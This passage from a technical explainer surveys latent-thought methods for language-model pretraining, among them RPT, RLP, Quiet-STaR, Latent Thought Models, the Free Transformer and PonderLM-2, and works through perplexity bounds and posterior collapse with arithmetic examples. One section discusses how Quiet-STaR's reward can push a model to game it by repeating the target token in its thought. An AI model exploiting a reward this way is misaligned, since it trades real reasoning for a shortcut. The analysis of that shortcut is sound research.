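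The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base to follow instructions, then applied their method to web text and selected mathematics questions. Accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.8% on MMLU-Pro and from 20.6% to 27.2% on AIME 2024. After further reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, the method's advantage on AIME 2024 shrank from 6.6 percentage points to 2.3.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* combines a similar reward with thoughts that a teacher model, gpt-oss-120b, inserted into web text. Llama-3-8B first learned to imitate these thoughts. It then wrote its own thoughts and continuations for new text, and gpt-oss-120b gave a reward of 1 to each continuation that matched the original well enough. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics questions.

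| Training on web text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| Raw text, 10.5 billion tokens | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| Text with the teacher's thoughts, 10.5 billion tokens | 22.2% | 34.8% |
| Teacher's thoughts, then rewarded thoughts, 8.7 billion tokens | 33.5% | 37.9% |

The 11-point gain from rewarding the model's own thoughts shrank to three points after the final stage. The token counts exclude the teacher model's computation, and the teacher is about 15 times as large as the student. With Qwen3-8B, a stronger starting model, the five scores averaged 59.0% without additional training and 59.5% after both kinds of additional training.

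Another 2026 successor, *LoopRPT*, applies RPT to models that refine an internal state over several passes instead of writing thoughts.

### Thoughts before and after the continuation is known

BoLT approximates the posterior over thoughts given the continuation, whereas Quiet-STaR, RPT and RLP sample from π(z | prefix). Suppose a model is computing 17 × 24 and generates the useful thought "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68" only 2% of the time. The probability of 408 is 0.9 after this thought and 0.01 after any other. A group of 16 thoughts sampled from the prefix then has only a 28% chance of containing the useful one. Conditioning on the answer 408 raises the probability of the useful thought from 2% to 0.018 / 0.0278, or 65%, for each sample.

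But a thought written with hindsight can also reveal the answer. BoLT has to correct for thoughts like "the answer is 408", which a model that sees just the prefix can write only if it has predicted 408. A model also needs prefix-only thoughts when it generates new text, because there is no continuation to see. Hindsight thoughts help with generation only after a model has learned to produce similar ones without seeing the continuation.

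Some methods combine the two. Kim and colleagues built synthetic megadocs that place each hindsight thought, 424 tokens long on average, before the text it explains. The student trained on these megadocs and so learned to produce such thoughts from the earlier text alone. Li's group also trained on a task that showed the model the sentence after the missing one, which narrows the possibilities without revealing the target. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, the model first learns from hindsight thoughts and later writes prefix-only thoughts, although the teacher still chooses where they go.

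### Which tokens benefit

Zelikman and colleagues suspect that additional thought has little or no effect on predicting most online text. After "the person is run-", for example, a good model can already predict "ing". In their experiments, thoughts hardly improved the average prediction, and the gains were concentrated on difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the beginning of a step in a proof.

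They also point out that thoughts cannot help a model that already predicts the text perfectly. A thought generated from the prefix adds computation but no new information, so it should help most when one forward pass is not enough to make full use of the prefix.

RPT removes easy tokens in advance so that it doesn't waste thoughts on them. RLP doesn't need this filter, because thoughts that predict a token equally well have no effect on training, but the model still has to generate all 16 thoughts. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report a larger average effect than Quiet-STaR's. The loss on Wikipedia articles fell from 1.77 to 1.50 nats per token after RLP.

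### Compute and starting models

These methods are difficult to compare fairly with ordinary pretraining because generating thoughts takes extra computation. Hatamizadeh's group estimated that RLP on 170 million tokens of text used about as much computation as ordinary training on 6 billion tokens. On the same dataset, RLP scored 43.4% and the model trained on 6 billion tokens scored 38.0%. The estimate favours ordinary training because the group counted each generated token as a training token, although generating a token takes only about a third as much arithmetic. However, generation uses hardware less efficiently. One RLP step took 2.25 times as long as a step of supervised fine-tuning with the same batch size.

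The choice of baseline matters more than these details. The compute-matched comparison shows that RLP can beat additional ordinary training, but not that it is the best use of the computation, because the comparison did not include writing hindsight thoughts and training on them, or reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

The starting model also matters, because rewards can only reinforce thoughts that it already writes sometimes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the OctoThinker experiment, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved Qwen models but failed on Llama models, whose earlier training contained less reasoning. RPT started with a reasoning model, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The Nemotron model used for RLP had trained partly on text from other language models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

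RLP can work before pretraining is finished. It raised the average score of a Nemotron checkpoint taken a fifth of the way through pretraining from 12.1% to 24.1%. But that checkpoint's training data may already have included a good deal of reasoning. The large gains on Llama-3-8B came after the model had been trained to imitate a teacher's thoughts. Quiet-STaR is the best evidence that the reward can work without such preparation, but its scores remained low, though its thoughts were also much shorter.

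### Forecasts of a text

A thought that predicts the next token well may be a reader's forecast that has little in common with what the author was thinking. One of RLP's sample documents is a news story about a student ornament-design competition, cut off just before it explains what the winning classes will do or receive. The model's thought is that the article is listing practical details and the next sentence will probably add another, such as a prize. The reporter already knew what the winners would get. RPT's thoughts are also forecasts of this kind. They deal with common phrases, page formatting and whether the next token starts with a space.

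Some thoughts involve hardly any reasoning. Zelikman's group found that some of the most useful thoughts were close to the continuation. In one, the model wrote that a step tends to be "the more difficult" just before the author called it the "trickiest". Dong and colleagues object that Quiet-STaR's reward encourages the model to take a shortcut by simply repeating the target token in the thought.

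Quiet-STaR ignores negative rewards, which could contribute to this. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.2 and each thought just names a token sampled from the model's own distribution. Naming the right token raises its probability to 0.96, and naming a wrong one lowers the right token's probability to 0.01. The rewards are +1.57 for one thought in five and −3.00 for the rest, so the average is −2.1, which discourages the shortcut. If training ignores the negative rewards, however, the model learns only from the correct guesses.

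*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) raises the more general problem that raw text provides no objective check of correctness. These methods therefore use next-token prediction as a pseudo-reward, though the paper still considers them effective preparation for later reinforcement learning. As with training on answers, the rewards also reinforce thoughts that lead to a writer's wrong guesses. Before a wrong guess of 398, for example, a good thought might be that the writer has already made several mistakes in the document, which is a sound reason to expect a wrong answer but was not the writer's reason for choosing 398.

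## Latent vectors in place of written thoughts

Written thoughts are slow to generate, and a model that samples one leaves out all the others. Some researchers therefore use latent variables that are vectors, lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns during pretraining. In some models the vectors are random, with a prior and a posterior, like the type of writer in the arithmetic example. In others they are intermediate results that the network computes from the prefix. Researchers have called both "latent thoughts".

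### Latent Thought Models

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation*, pretrained language models that draw a set of vectors, z, once for each text. Every number in z has a standard normal prior, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A transformer then generates the text. Each of its layers has its own share of the vectors and reads them through attention at every token, but the transformer sees only the last 256 tokens of the text:

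p(x | z) = Π_n p(x_n | z, previous 256 tokens)

Since z stays fixed throughout a text, it has the form of a document-level latent, but nobody specifies what it should represent.

Summing over all possible vectors is infeasible, so the researchers maximise the ELBO, the computable lower bound on log p(x). For each text, the guess at the posterior, q, is a normal distribution with a separate mean μ and standard deviation σ for every number in z:

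ELBO = average over q of log p(x | z) − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term favours vectors that make the text probable. The second is a charge for the information that the vectors contain about the text. For a single number in z, the charge is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If μ is 0 and σ is 1, q equals the prior and the KL penalty is zero. If μ is 2 and σ is 0.1, q specifies the number more precisely and the penalty is 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits.

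Training runs at two speeds. For each text in a batch, the algorithm takes at least 16 gradient steps on μ and σ, with a learning rate of about 0.3, while keeping the decoder (the transformer that generates the text) fixed. It then takes one step on the decoder's weights, with a learning rate of at most 0.0004. As in EM, the algorithm first infers z and then refits the model. The researchers compare the fast updates to memory for particular events and the slow ones to learned skills such as grammar.

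The models come in three sizes, with 3, 6 and 12 layers, and were trained on OpenWebText, which contains about 8 billion tokens of web text. The table compares them with GPT-2-Large. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token in nats, so a perplexity of 3 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Gradient steps per text | Computation per training token, in billions of operations | Perplexity on held-out OpenWebText |
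|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTM-Small | 38 million | 16 | 4.1 | 11.85 |
| LTM-Medium | 51 million | 16 | 5.5 | 10.95 |
| LTM-Large | 76 million | 64 | 32.2 | 3.05 |
| GPT-2-Large | 762 million | None | 5.3 | 11.5 |

LTM-Large reached a perplexity of 3.05 after training on only 3 billion tokens. Its advantage was also large on other collections. After 0.9 billion tokens, its perplexity on WikiText was 3.66, compared with 30.09 for GPT-2-Large and 52.49 for an ordinary 76-million-parameter model that Kong and colleagues trained on 105 billion tokens. LTM-Large is small, but training it takes about 70 times as much computation per token as training the ordinary model of the same size.

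### How to read a perplexity of 3.05

An ordinary model predicts each token from the tokens before it. The perplexity of a Latent Thought Model comes from vectors that the algorithm has fitted to the text being scored, including the tokens still to be predicted. According to the blog *Daily Paper Reading*, the released evaluation code first fits μ and σ to the test text and then computes

perplexity = exp((−log p(x | z) + KL) / number of tokens)

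The blog's author therefore questions whether one can compare the result with ordinary perplexity.

Fitting z to the test text is fair in itself, because the KL term adds bits for whatever z reveals about the text. Suppose a text consists of two answers to 17 × 24 by the same writer, both of them 408. Its probability is 0.703, or 0.508 bits. A model that has seen both answers might set z to "calculated" with certainty. The answers then add zero bits, but the KL term adds −log₂ 0.7, or 0.515 bits, so the total is slightly higher than the exact value. Without the KL term, the total would be zero, and any model that could copy the text into z would appear to predict perfectly.

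If the calculation includes the whole KL term, the result is an upper bound on the model's true perplexity, and Kong and colleagues label their results on other collections as upper bounds. But the bound applies to the text as a whole and doesn't measure how well the model predicts the next token while writing. In theory, the whole-text probability and the next-token predictions agree, because the probability of a text is the product of its posterior predictive probabilities, but computing those would require inferring z again from each successive prefix. When generating text, the researchers infer z once, from the prompt, and leave updating it after each new token to future work.

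The 3.05 figure is therefore closer to a measure of how compactly the model can encode a text it has already seen. It is also surprisingly low. It equals 1.6 bits per token, less than half of GPT-2-Large's 3.5, and a valid bound can't be lower on average than the entropy of the text. A fairer comparison would use predictions made from prefixes alone.

Results for generated text, where the model can't look ahead, are good but much less dramatic. Given 50-token prompts, LTM-Large scored 0.974 on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, compared with 0.955 for GPT-2-Medium with the better of its sampling methods. Without prompts, GPT-2-Large did better. Its samples had a perplexity of 60.4 under a larger GPT-2 model, compared with 87.1 for samples from LTM-Large (lower is better). These results don't contradict the bound. If only one random draw of z in 2^100 led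 to realistic text, almost every sample would be poor, but this would add 100 bits to a text's negative log-likelihood, or about 0.1 bits per token over 1,000 tokens.

The models also did well on GSM8K for their size. Given five worked examples, LTM-Small outperformed a version of GPT-2-Medium fine-tuned on such problems, although the test counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts was right. This result is better evidence of predictive ability than the perplexity, because the algorithm inferred z from the prompt without seeing the answer.

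Kong's group also found that perplexity improved with more gradient steps per text and more latent vectors, while the number of layers made little difference. The gain from extra steps is partly a measurement effect, because even with the same decoder, more steps can bring q closer to the true posterior, which tightens the bound and lowers the reported perplexity.

### Posterior collapse

In posterior collapse, the decoder ignores z and q becomes equal to the prior. The ELBO then reduces to the score of an ordinary language model. Collapse can be the best solution, as Altabaa and Lafferty found when they tried to separate a pretrained model's responses by strategy.

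The text with two right answers shows why. The table gives the number of bits needed to encode it, for decoders with and without access to the first answer when predicting the second. When a decoder uses z, q assigns probability 1 to the writer having calculated.

| Decoder | Cost of the answers | KL term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the first answer, ignores z | 0.508 | 0 | 0.508 |
| Sees the first answer, uses z | 0 | 0.515 | 0.515 |
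| Can't see the first answer, ignores z | 0.908 | 0 | 0.908 |
| Can't see the first answer, uses z | 0 | 0.515 | 0.515 |

A decoder that sees the first answer can infer the type of writer from it, so z offers no benefit. Even with the exact posterior as q, the total would only equal 0.508. If the decoder can't see the first answer, z is its only source of information about the writer, and using it saves about 0.4 bits.

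Latent Thought Models limit the decoder to a 256-token window so that it has to rely on the latent vectors, z, for information from earlier in the text. Jianwen Xie's slides on the model show this window with texts of 1,024 tokens, so for most of each text, the decoder can't see the beginning.

The short window doesn't seem to be enough by itself to prevent collapse. For comparison, Kong and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which a second network reads each text and outputs μ and σ in one step. The VAE had an identical decoder but still collapsed, with a perplexity of 29.96 and repetitive samples. The researchers suggest that the second network's early estimates are far from the true posterior and that reducing the KL term is an easy way for it to improve. Fitting μ and σ separately to each text avoids this problem. The experiment therefore supports their method of inference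 more than it supports the short window.

The opposite of collapse is a z that contains almost the whole text. In a 12-layer model with 96 latent vectors, the vectors for the first eight layers were enough to reconstruct about 65% of the text, and those for the first ten reconstructed over 95%. Such a z is more like a compressed copy of the text than a hidden cause like the author's topic or purpose, which leaves many choices of wording open.

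### Random codes in the Free Transformer

Fleuret (2025), in *The Free Transformer*, added random latent variables to an otherwise ordinary decoder language model. The technology news site The Decoder, in *Meta's Free Transformer introduces a new approach to LLM decision-making*, retells an example in which a model writes film reviews. With an ordinary transformer, the review becomes positive or negative only as the model samples words, and the model has to keep inferring which it is from what it has already written. A random code drawn in advance could determine whether the review will be positive or negative before the model starts writing.

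The Free Transformer is trained as a VAE. An encoder converts the training text into codes that help the decoder predict it. When the model generates new text, it has no text to encode, so it draws the codes at random. The encoder adds about 3% to the computation, and results on programming and mathematics tasks improved by about 3% to 11%.

The codes don't let the model represent any new distributions over text, because summing over them always gives a distribution that can be written as a sequence of next-token probabilities. For example, if half of all reviews are positive, an ordinary model can also produce positive reviews half the time. Any benefit must come from making the distribution easier to learn or compute. A decoder that receives the code for "positive" can use it directly, whereas an ordinary decoder has to recover the same information from the prefix at every token.

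The encoder must pass on some information about the text, but not too much. If the codes contain nothing, the decoder is an ordinary language model. If they contain the whole text, the decoder learns to copy from them and will produce nonsense when given random codes. The improved results suggest that Fleuret's codes avoid both extremes, because neither would help the model solve new problems. The results don't show that the codes correspond to choices human authors make.

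### Hidden states computed before each token

In *PonderLM-2* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a "latent thought" is a vector computed without randomness. At each position, the network processes the prefix and produces its last hidden state, the vector an ordinary model would use to predict the next token. PonderLM-2 first feeds this vector back into the network as an additional input, then predicts the next token. The whole model is pretrained this way on ordinary text.

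A model with one such vector per token uses roughly twice as much computation for each token it generates, so the researchers compared it with an ordinary model twice its size. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter PonderLM-2 on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. It clearly outperformed the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained on the same data, both at predicting text and on a range of other tasks. Performance kept improving as the model computed more vectors before each token.

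If h(prefix) is the vector, the model's prediction is

p(next token | prefix) = p(next token | prefix, h(prefix))

The prefix determines h completely, so there is no sum over h, and observing the next token can't change its value. In the arithmetic example, the probability that the writer did the calculation rises from 0.7 to 0.96 after we see the answer 408. But h has the same value whether the writer goes on to publish 408 or 398, so there is no posterior to infer.

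"Latent" therefore means something different when applied to the hidden state h. The survey *The Latent Space* uses the word for a vector inside the predictor, and h is latent only in that sense. It did not help produce the training text, though it may contain an estimate of something that did.

Because the vector isn't random, gradients can pass directly through it, and training needs neither an ELBO nor reinforcement learning. The loss is the usual next-token loss, so it can be compared directly with an ordinary model's, unlike the perplexity of a Latent Thought Model. A single vector can also represent uncertainty by encoding several possibilities with their probabilities, such as "this writer calculates" and "this writer guesses". RLP, by contrast, penalises a model that writes the first 70% of the time and the second otherwise.

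Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, had earlier introduced Coconut, a method that feeds a network's hidden states back into it. Training starts from examples with written reasoning and replaces the written steps with vectors in stages, beginning with the first step. Only the text remaining after the vectors counts towards the loss, so nothing requires the vectors to encode the steps they replace. PonderLM-2 has no written reasoning to replace. Its results show that additional computation before each token improves prediction, which would be useful whether or not the computation resembled the thinking of the text's author.

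### What next-token data determine

Since nobody labels these vectors, it isn't clear how much the training text determines about them. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) studies this question mathematically, without training any networks. In its basic setting, a network condenses the prefix into a state z, and a final step called the readout turns z into next-token probabilities.

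The data determine the correct next-token probabilities after each prefix. A state is sufficient if those probabilities can be calculated from it, so a sufficient state must distinguish any two prefixes that call for different predictions. No other state allows a lower loss. If a state doesn't record whether a writer's first answer was right, no readout can recover that information, and the loss on second answers is 0.55 bits higher than necessary, as calculated in the opening section.

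The data do not determine the coordinates in which the network stores the state. Let U be the readout's weights, so that Uz gives a score for each token. Multiplying the state by any invertible matrix G and the weights by its inverse leaves every score unchanged:

(U G⁻¹)(G z) = U z

A network might store two quantities a and b as a + b and a − b, and its predictions would be the same as if it stored them separately. So next-token data give no reason to interpret the first number in a state as one particular property of the author.

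This freedom affects results from linear probes less. If a probe can recover from z the probability that a writer is calculating, another can recover it equally well from Gz, because its weights can compensate for G. But G can change the distances and angles between states without changing the predictions.

The same problem affects Latent Thought Models, although their prior rules out some transformations of z. Stretching z would make its distribution differ from the standard normal prior, but rotating it would not. The decoder's weights could reverse the rotation, so the rotated model would generate exactly the same distribution of text.

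The data determine a sufficient state less fully than Hong suggests in describing it as identified up to an invertible change of coordinates. A state can also include numbers that the readout ignores. And a state that is sufficient for predicting the next token may not be sufficient for predicting later ones, as in the earlier example of a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit.

Some methods train a network to predict its own next state. If f is the function that makes the prediction, the loss is the average of

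‖f(z_t) − z_{t+1}‖²

This loss can reach zero without the network learning anything. If the state is the same vector after every prefix, predicting the next state is trivial, but the readout has no information about the prefix and can do no better than assigning each token its overall frequency. In the pairs of answers, it would always give 408 a probability of 0.73, whatever the first answer was. In a process where each of 50,000 equally common tokens determines the next, an ideal predictor has a next-token loss of zero, while the constant state gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token.

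Posterior collapse has a milder effect, because a decoder that doesn't use z can still predict from earlier tokens, and the model loses only the contribution of z. In Hong's setting the state is the readout's only input, so collapse to a constant state destroys the prediction as well. Adding the ordinary next-token loss would rule out this solution, because a constant state would then perform badly.

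A low next-token loss doesn't guarantee a well-behaved state either. Suppose the state contains everything needed to predict the next token, plus one number that changes randomly from token to token and that the readout ignores. The token predictions can still be perfect. But if the network computes several future states without reading new tokens, it can't follow the random changes, and its average squared error in the state grows in proportion to the number of steps, so after eight steps it is eight times as large as after one. If each step instead shrinks existing errors by 10%, the factor is about 4.3 after eight steps and never exceeds 5.3.

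Hong applies this result to methods such as Coconut that repeatedly feed a hidden state back into the network. The error matters for the text only if later computation uses the affected part of the state. In PonderLM-2, the next-token loss also scores the prediction made after the extra steps, so training can correct errors that affect that prediction. The loss does not check predictions made after more steps than the model used in training.
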